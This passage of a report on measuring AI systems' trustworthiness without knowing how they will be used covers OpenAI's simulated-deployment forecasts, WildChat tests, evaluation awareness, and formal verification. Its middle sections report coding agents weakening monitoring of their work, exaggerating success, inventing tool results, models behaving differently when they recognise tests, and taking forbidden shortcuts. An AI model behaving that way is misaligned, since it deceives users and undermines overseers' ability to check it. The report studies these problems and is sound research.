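The developer of a general-purpose language model can't easily limit its use to conditions it was tested in, whereas a railway company that has never tested its obstacle detector in fog can switch it off in fog. A *large language model* is a neural network that learns from a huge amount of text how to continue any text it receives. Companies offer these models as assistants that answer questions and write programs, and increasingly as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by running commands, searching the web and editing files. The same model may explain fractions to a child and then check a contract for a lawyer. Users decide what to use it for, and new uses appear all the time.

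A developer can still randomly sample these uses without describing them. Conversations with ChatGPT pass through the computers of its developer, OpenAI, so OpenAI can pick stored conversations at random, much as the customer in the previous section could pick pictures from its cameras.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explains that developers usually can't share users' conversations because they are private, so the most informative evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what OpenAI provided for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release: access to the model and its raw reasoning, a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire. The list includes no records of how people use OpenAI's models.

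Rates of misbehaviour measured in one group of users can be badly wrong for another. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from the research organization Transluce, where Zhang works. In 1.9% of the public sessions, the agent seriously weakened the review or monitoring of its work without permission. This happened in none of Transluce's 3,671 sessions. Agents seriously exaggerated their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. The two collections may differ in their users, tasks and models, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but neither group's rates would have predicted the other's well.

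### A new model answers old prompts

Even OpenAI has no user conversations with a model it hasn't released. In June 2026, its researchers published a partial solution in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). They had each new model answer messages that people had sent to the previous one.

They first draw a random user message from recent conversations with the old model. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, delete the rest, and let the new model write the next answer. Another language model, the *grader*, then checks the answer for a particular kind of misbehavior. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the share of answers with that misbehavior when model $X$ answers messages from conversations with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the share once people are using $X$. The forecast is simply

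$$r(\text{new}) \approx r(\text{new} \to \text{old}).$$

After the release, the same grader checks a sample of real conversations with the new model to measure how accurate the forecast was. The method simulates only one answer per conversation, so it leaves out how users would have reacted to that answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

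The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned the content of an answer, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing web search results.

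Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out enterprise customers, software that connects to the models directly, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Strictly speaking, their forecasts cover only the remaining conversations.

The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and, on April 20, registered new forecasts, which they use as their main results. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced these forecasts. But OpenAI didn't have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

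### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI regularly uses in its safety tests. These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges in a summary of the study that selecting prompts this way makes a test less informative about how often a behaviour occurs across all uses.

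Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content and three changes of model, which makes 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model produced any in response to these prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the difficult prompts were right seven times out of ten and the other method nine, a difference that could easily be luck. But the three cases also show a weakness in the difficult prompts, which did not detect that extremist content in actual use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

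The simulation also estimates the rates themselves. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
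| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means that the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. Simply using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three.

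Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation did no better than the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of them but slightly worse on average. The average depends on how the study scored a forecast. If $p$ is the predicted rate and $k$ the actual one, the penalty is

$$L(p) = -\big[\,k \ln p + (1-k)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

which is smallest when $p = k$ and grows quickly when a forecast makes a fairly common event look almost impossible. The last two rows of the table caused most of the simulation's losses against the no-change assumption. Most of its gains came from the first row, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. With so few behaviors deciding the outcome, a different list of 20 might well have produced a different winner.

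The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This pattern is of limited use to a developer, who doesn't know before the release which rates will change.

The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the difficult prompts do is also fairly weak. The simulation did better on seven of nine kinds of content with the March forecasts, which chance could explain (p = 0.13), and on eight with the April forecasts (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then found an error that had made the difficult prompts look like worse predictors than they were. After the correction, the simulation did better on six of nine (p = 0.047), which they say no longer counts as a confirmatory result.

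Across all three new models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation must come from large, stable differences in how often the behaviors occur. Models misstate tool results far more often than they produce extremist content, for example, and a forecaster who knew only such differences would already do fairly well.

The simulation can also reveal misbehavior that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through a simulated release would have found it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, a search through about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new type of misbehavior occurred in at most about 0.003% of conversations. Misbehavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing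 fewer than ten times. But they assume that the search detects everything that appears at least ten times, and their only evidence for this is calculator hacking.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If it misses a certain kind of deception, both figures omit it and can still agree perfectly. The MRI studies described earlier had a similar problem when the same processing affected both an algorithm's input and the reference image. Graders that look for deception also rely on the model's written reasoning being honest and readable, and Williams and colleagues warn that it may not stay that way.

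### Changed prompts or an unfaithful test?

A forecast can fail because people send different messages to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations after the release. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

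$$\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new})} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}}_{\text{changed prompts}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})}}_{\text{test environment}}.$$

The the numerator and denominator of the last fraction use the same model and messages, so apart from random error, only the environment can make the fraction differ from 1. The two factors can partly cancel. If changed prompts doubled a forecast and the environment divided it by four, the forecast would be half the true rate.

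The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the environment fell short mainly because they ran the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

This result is good news for forecasting, since software is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge about future users. But it comes from four successive models used in the same product within seven months. Williams and colleagues say the result shouldn't count as evidence of robustness when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because people will then make requests that the old conversations don't contain. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more over the months one model was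 in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions while they were in use, which may explain some of the variation.

An agent's environment is much harder to reproduce than a chat. A single task may involve hundreds of commands, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the systems' replies, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier replies, and read-only access to network services.

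A language model judged how realistic the result was by comparing the real ending of a session with a simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. A believable reply can still be wrong, so this doesn't prove that forecasts for agents will be accurate. But when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated replies, its rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones.

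### Old public chats as a substitute

OpenAI's researchers also tried the method on *WildChat*, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. This fairly directly tests the thesis that trust requires a known deployment distribution. Users got free access to the models then behind ChatGPT and agreed in return that their chats could become public. The collection is a convenience sample of volunteers, and it is two to three years out of date.

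Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in actual use. Forecasts based on these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 6 or 18, and one that is off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24.

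These results contradict the strongest version of the thesis, that a test is uninformative unless its cases come from the known conditions of use. Tests using WildChat did not meet that condition but were still useful. According to Sheahan and Carroll, they even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in actual use, although none of the old conversations could have contained it.

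But outsiders know about the factor of 2.44 only because OpenAI checked the forecasts against its private data. Sheahan and Carroll write that there was little reason to expect the method to work before that check. An outsider who applied it to another company's model would have to assume that WildChat represents that company's users as well as it represents OpenAI's. It may not, because it consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

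Some errors were much larger than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which added two older models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. An outsider who forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 answers would therefore have to allow for a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. Using WildChat to predict which of two models shows more of a given misbehavior gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

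The forecasts were far worse for behavior typical of agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehavior that they associate with longer tasks and tools, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a job. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they give a model few opportunities to misreport its work on a long task. The forecasts for these six were also checked against ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Old chats would probably be an even worse guide to behavior in Codex, where people give the model much longer tasks.

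Outsiders also usually can't read a model's raw reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for deception and similar behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference may be due to chance.

WildChat seems more useful for ranking models overall. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of its prompts, and asked a grader whether anything was wrong with each answer. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, an auditing tool by the AI company Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). This is surprising because Petri uses invented conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up something that also matters in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults. They don't know which is right. If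 it's the second, both tests could rank the models correctly by everyday quality but be poor guides to how they behave in dangerous cases.

### When a model can recognize a test

A language model may behave differently for a tester than for a customer because it can often tell them apart. A photograph classifier, by contrast, treats a picture the same way whoever supplies it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, or its stated belief that it is being tested. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of tests for misbehavior.

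Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks, without saying where they came from, and asked whether each was from a test or real use. It labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real use. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests came mainly from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

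The probability that the detector reports a test differs by more than 93 percentage points between standard tests and real use. The total variation distance between the two must be at least that large, so the general bound from the earlier section allows almost any failure rate in use, however well the model does on the tests. This bound may be far too pessimistic, since most of the clues that distinguish tests from use may not affect whether the model fails.

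The detector's figure for simulated releases was 5.1%, almost the same as for real use. This removes one obvious difference between the two but doesn't prove that the gap is small, because another detector might detect a difference that this one missed.

A clue that a model is being tested doesn't distort the result if the model ignores it. When GPT-5.2 took a set of 15 tests for scheming (secretly working against its instructions or its overseers), its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Most of the mentions in testing came from a single test about sabotaging safety research, and there were none in eight of the tests.

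Written reasoning may not show everything, so Anthropic also looks for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of its Claude models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that such signs were connected to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts. For Claude Opus 5.5 the share was 36%. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't use them to adjust the audit's other results.

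### Worse in tests than in use

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models they examined made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

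The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the study, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded 18% of the time when told that the same test was about *prompt injection*, where somebody hides instructions in a text to hijack an agent. A model told to expect prompt injection may well treat a genuine warning as a hidden instruction and ignore it.

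The experiment shows that a wrong guess about the purpose can lower a score, but not how much of the original gap comes from such guesses. The test situations may also have been harder than the real ones, just as the pictures in the rebuilt ImageNet test were harder than those in the original test.

A smaller experiment seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test changes little. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that invites cheating and added a sentence to the instructions saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, changed little, from 57% to 53%. But the added sentence also revealed that the test was about behaviour, so it may have worked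 more like naming the correct purpose. The result is tentative, as peralice says. It comes from a couple of days' work with one added sentence, which peralice picked from an earlier post as the most telling change.

Testers have no fixed correction for evaluation awareness, because in these experiments the direction of the error depended on the model and its guess about the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use (together with simulated releases), and audits in which testers try to provoke misbehavior. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI added that each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness, so the problem may grow. A scenario that seemed real to one model may seem staged to the next, and a change in the score could come from the model's behavior or from its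 suspicion that it is being tested.

Outsiders are starting to get a closer look at these tests. In November 2026, Transluce announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI to find out how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, where a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

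### When the "simulation" is real

A model can also mistake real use for a test, as GPT-5.2 did with some of the real conversations it had to label. This mistake could be dangerous when the model acts as an agent. For example, testers might ask an agent to break into a simulated network without realizing that a configuration error has given it access to the internet. If the agent still thinks it is in a simulation, it might attack a real company's computers, even if it would never do so knowingly.

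Good behavior in situations that a model recognizes as real is therefore not enough. Suppose an agent takes a share $m$ of its real tasks for simulations, and acts harmfully in a share $q_s$ of those and a share $q_r$ of the others. Its overall rate of harmful actions is

$$R = (1-m)\,q_r + m\,q_s .$$

If the agent misjudges one real task in 100, and acts harmfully in 10% of the tasks it misjudges and 0.1% of the others, its overall rate of harmful action is about 0.2%, twice that of an agent that never misjudges a task. To estimate the misjudgment rate $m$, a tester would need records of real tasks and would also have to find out what the agent took each task to be.

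### Sampling agents' tasks by frequency and harm

A random sample of past use seldom contains a rare catastrophic failure. If one happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*, which means testing risky situations more often and then reweighting the results. The railway testers could do the same with fog and a low sun.

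Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's tasks gives it a chance to delete a customer's data by mistake. A random sample of 10,000 tasks contains about ten of these. If the agent handles all ten correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such tasks is still 26%, so wrongful deletions could occur in up to 259 of every million tasks. If the tester instead draws 5,000 of the dangerous tasks and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the agent handles all the dangerous ones correctly, the upper bound falls to about 0.6 wrongful deletions per million tasks. The estimate for ordinary tasks becomes only slightly less precise.

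To decide where extra tests are worth the effort, the tester also has to consider how bad each failure would be. Let $p_i$ be the share of tasks of kind $i$, $q_i$ the agent's failure rate on them and $h_i$ the harm that one failure does. The expected harm per task is

$$H = \sum_i p_i\, q_i\, h_i .$$

Suppose a wrongful deletion is as bad as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, and the agent makes an ordinary mistake in 1% of its tasks. Ordinary mistakes then contribute 0.01 to $H$. After the random sample, deletions could contribute up to 0.26, so the worst case depends almost entirely on tasks that the tester has hardly examined. After the stratified sample, deletions contribute at most 0.0006. The factor of 1,000 is a value judgment that no test can supply.

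The length of the tasks matters too. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the other steps, the risk is 0.1% for a task of ten steps and almost 5% for one of 500. A test of short tasks would miss most of this risk. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused the internal use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents. It concluded that tests should match real use in the mix and length of tasks, and it turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI said that improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in use.

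That is useful evidence about how to repair known faults. But past incidents can't show how often an agent will fail, because they were chosen for having gone wrong. The simulated releases did measure frequencies, but they used uniform samples and mostly covered chats. Williams and colleagues leave stratified sampling of rare, severe failures to future work, and it would also require reliable values for the shares $p_i$. If dangerous tasks made up 1% of the agent's work instead of 0.1%, the limit of 0.6 wrongful deletions per million tasks would be ten times too low, and only someone with access to records of the agent's use could notice.

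## Can trustworthiness be shown without knowing the deployment distribution?

The methods described so far estimate how often a system fails, so they need cases from the deployment distribution or some knowledge of how the test cases differ from it. Engineers can also gather evidence that doesn't start from a failure rate. They can try to prove that a system never fails, make it refuse unfamiliar cases, test each group of cases separately, search for failures, or study how the system reaches its answers. If one of these approaches works for a system without knowledge of the deployment distribution, the thesis that trust requires such knowledge is wrong for that system.

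### Proofs about ordinary software

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs. This is particularly valuable against attackers, who may search for the one file in a trillion that crashes a program and then send it every day. A failure rate estimated from ordinary use would not predict how often the program crashes under such an attack.

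Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. A small, separate program checked every proof, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning.

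These proofs still depend on assumptions about the conditions of use. They cover programs running on a model of the RISC-V processor design with a fixed amount of memory. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's own remark that most people run the libraries on other processors with different supporting code. Leip's team at the security company Zellic published a proof for x86, a much more common design, but that proof assumes the exact processor of the team's test machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that any checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

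A user of such a proof therefore has to know which machine will run the program and how large the inputs can get, much as an operational design domain lists permitted conditions, but not how often each input will occur. This refutes the thesis as a claim about all software, though Nessler and colleagues never claimed that. In footnotes, they limit their argument to learned systems for which nobody can give a full proof, and they accept verification in the special cases where a formal specification can be written.

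### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a program, so engineers can try to prove things about it. The simplest method is to track the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1. One unit outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, another outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. If the engineers consider negative and positive inputs separately, one of the units always outputs zero, and the limit is 1 in both cases. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

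A network with 50 such units could require up to $2^{50}$ separate cases, about a quadrillion. Better methods need far fewer because they track how the units depend on each other, but size remains a problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a July 2026 contest between 13 verification programs and call neural network verification "an open problem". In a typical task, the program has to prove that a classifier of handwritten digits gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of a given picture, or find a nearby picture that changes the answer. A set of 100 such tasks can take at most six hours of computing.

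Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to the limit may violate a property in one piece of software and satisfy it in another. They could settle such disputes for the contest only by specifying which version of the software ran the networks. A buyer would likewise have to know which software and hardware will run the network.

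### A certificate for one photograph

*Randomized smoothing* also works on large networks, because it needs only the network's answers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of a picture, add random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and run an ordinary classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier gives the most common answer.

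Suppose that the share of noisy copies labeled "cat" is at least $p_A$, and that no other class gets more than $p_B$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the smoothed answer remains "cat" for every picture closer to the original than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their pixel values. With only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the formula becomes $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

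To see why, we can suppose that somebody changes the picture slightly. Most noisy copies of the new picture could also have been noisy copies of the old one, so "cat" can't suddenly become rare. The worst case is a classifier that answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary, and a change that moves the picture straight toward the other side. After a change of size $d$, this classifier still labels a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies "cat". That share stays above half if $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

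In the dog-and-cat example, pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the noise has $\sigma = 0.5$. If the classifier labels all of 3,000 noisy copies "cat", the rule from earlier in the report shows with 95% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 99.9%. The radius is then $0.5 \times 3.09 = 1.55$. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and changing each by one step on the usual scale of 255 gives a distance of 1.52. The certificate therefore covers every change of that total size, including one that an attacker has calculated.

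The 3,000 copies are an ideal random sample because a computer draws the noise from a distribution the developer chose. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee in a general form, as a limit on how much the average answer can change when one known noise distribution replaces another at a given distance. The total variation bound from earlier in the report works similarly, but its second distribution is the deployment distribution, and the distance to it is usually unknown.

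This kind of certificate covers only a tiny neighborhood, and a photograph of the same cat at night is far outside it. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the classifier mistakes a small dog for a cat, the dog's picture gets a certificate too, and every nearby picture gets the same wrong answer.

A tester has to use a set of labeled pictures to measure how often an answer is both correct and certified. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5. That figure is an average over ImageNet's mix of pictures, so it can change with the mix, as an ordinary accuracy score can.

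### Why nobody can prove that a program finds tumors

The October 2026 proofs were possible because "exits without a memory error" is a property of the program itself that engineers can express in a formal language. "Reports a tumor whenever the patient has one" is a statement about patients, so proving it would require a formula that determines from the pixel values of any scan whether the patient has a tumor. Anyone with such a formula could use it as the detector. For some patients no formula could exist, because two people may have practically identical scans when only one of them is ill.

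Verification is more useful where a network receives a few measurements and engineers know what it should do with them. One of the competition's benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions from measurements such as distance and speed. Engineers can state, for example, that a network must never advise turning left toward a nearby aircraft. For a tumor detector, they can prove only partial properties, for example that a slight change in brightness doesn't alter the diagnosis. Proving these properties rules out some failures, but how often the diagnosis is right still depends on the patients the detector will be used on.

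### Refusing unfamiliar cases

A developer who can't show that a system handles every case can make it refuse some of them. In *selective prediction*, the system answers only when it meets some condition, usually a minimum confidence, and passes the other cases to a person. The share of cases that it answers is its *coverage*, and the *selective error* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter condition lowers the coverage and usually lowers the selective error as well. (A prediction set that contains every possible answer has much the same effect as a refusal.)

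In an earlier example, a classifier was right on 99% of clear cat pictures and 59% of unclear ones. In the test, 90% of pictures were clear, but only 60% were clear at the customer's site. The table shows what happens if the classifier gives no answer for unclear pictures.

| | Coverage in the test | Selective error in the test | Coverage at the site | Selective error at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
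| Answers everything | 100% | 5% | 100% | 17% |
| Refuses all unclear pictures | 90% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Refuses nine in ten unclear pictures | 91% | 1.4% | 64% | 3.5% |

If refusals are perfect, the customer gets the promised 1% error rate even though nobody knew the mix. The change in the mix causes extra refusals, which the customer can count without labels. This is a strong objection to the thesis, because the developer has made a true statement about the error rate at a site that nobody sampled.

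But in the last row, the classifier lets through only one unclear picture in ten, and its selective error at the site is still more than twice its error in the test. The developer therefore has to know how often the system recognizes the cases it should refuse, including kinds that nobody has collected. Goetz and colleagues warn that detectors of unfamiliar inputs can fail in similar ways to the models they protect, and may then offer no protection in the cases where patients need it. Neural networks can also be overconfident. For medium- and high-risk clinical uses, Goetz and colleagues advise against relying on such methods alone and want a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient.

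Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in several settings no method can reliably learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. One obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs can look just like familiar ones. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, and some practical applications may meet them.

An input can also be familiar while the right answer has changed. Goetz and colleagues discuss a program that predicts the course of breast cancer. Its developers trained it only on women, who have the disease about 100 times as often as men. If the record doesn't include the patient's sex, a detector might not flag a man's tumor measurements, even though the same measurements could mean something different for him. In this case the hospital can exclude men by a simple rule because somebody knows about the difference,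 but a detector can't supply that knowledge.

Refusals also have drawbacks. In the table, the share of pictures that a person has to sort rises from 10% in the test to 40% at the site. A hospital must know how common refused cases are to decide how many doctors it needs for them, and it can't learn that from the selective error. The refused cases may also come mostly from people who already get worse care. Goetz and colleagues consider selective use defensible in some circumstances, if the excluded patients see an expert and receive an equivalent standard of care.

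### Testing for the worst group

A tester who measures the failure rate of each group of cases can use the highest rate as an upper limit for any mix of those groups. The 85% accuracy on dogs in the first section gives a limit of this kind. Developers can also train a model to reduce its error on the worst group instead of its average error.

The limit doesn't cover groups that are missing from the tester's list, and it can also fail if the mix inside a listed group changes. Suppose a model is always right for young men and old women, but wrong for 4% of old men and 4% of young women. A test with equal numbers of all four shows a 2% error rate for each listed group (men, women, the young and the old), but the rate will be nearly 4% at a clinic that treats mainly old men.

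Goetz and colleagues expect such patterns in medicine. They note that the patients for whom a model is unreliable may not fit the usual divisions by sex, age or ethnicity, and often belong to combinations of these groups. Testing every combination separately would soon require too many labeled cases.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures directly, for example by choosing difficult cases or by having a program alter inputs until the system makes a mistake. Such a *stress test* requires hardly any knowledge of the deployment distribution, and a single failure disproves a claim that the system never fails. Stress tests are also good at finding faults that a random sample would probably miss.

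A stress test doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Suppose a tester photographs 500 black cats on black sofas and the classifier gets 200 of them wrong. If one in 10,000 of the customer's photographs is like this and equally hard, these errors add 0.004 percentage points to the failure rate. If one in 100 is, they add 0.4 points, four times the total failure rate that a customer with a 0.1% limit would tolerate. The stress test result is the same in both cases, so the customer has to find out how common such photographs are.

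A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because there may be failures where nobody looked. The fuzz tests of the open-source libraries had this weakness until Claude's proofs covered every input up to the size limit. No such proof is available for a system whose correct behavior nobody can write down, so the result depends on how well the testers search.

### Trust in the mechanism

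Goldman and Tsotsos use a distinction that Jacovi and others drew in 2021 between *extrinsic trust*, which rests on a testing process that covers the conditions of use well enough, and *intrinsic trust*, which rests on how the model reaches its decisions. A model that recognizes a banana by its yellow color and curved shape earns intrinsic trust, but one that recognizes a ship by the water around it doesn't. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that anyone can collect representative test images in many domains, so they recommend judging a model's decision process instead of its accuracy. They acknowledge that this is subjective, since people differ about what counts as a reasonable process.

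The approach is most convincing when it reveals a bad reason for a model's predictions. Anyone who knows that a model relies on water to recognize ships can predict that it will miss a ship in a dry dock, without testing it on photographs of dry docks. Researchers who found that a COVID-19 network relied partly on the markers at the edges of X-rays had grounds to reject it before trying it in another hospital.

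Evidence that a model gives right answers for a good reason is weaker than a formal proof. A model that recognizes bananas by their yellow color and curved shape will probably fail on unripe ones, and a shop still has to know how many of its bananas are green to work out the model's failure rate. The explanation also has to be complete. If researchers understand why a model gives the right answers in the cases they examined but can't account for some of its internal activity, that activity might determine the answer under other conditions. A full account of the mechanism would come close to a formal proof, and it would have to cover all the conditions in which people will use the model.

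*Interpretability* researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, have become less hopeful about such full accounts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into parts people can interpret. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and finding its cause.

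One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its reasoning may reveal less about how it reached an answer. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

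## What can be learned after release, and at what cost?

Once a system is in live use, its cases come from the deployment distribution, so evaluators can use a random sample of them without weighting it or modeling how often it is foggy. But somebody still has to find out the correct outputs, and the failures in the sample may already have hurt people. It therefore makes sense to learn as much as possible from live cases before anyone acts on the system's answers.

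### Silent trials

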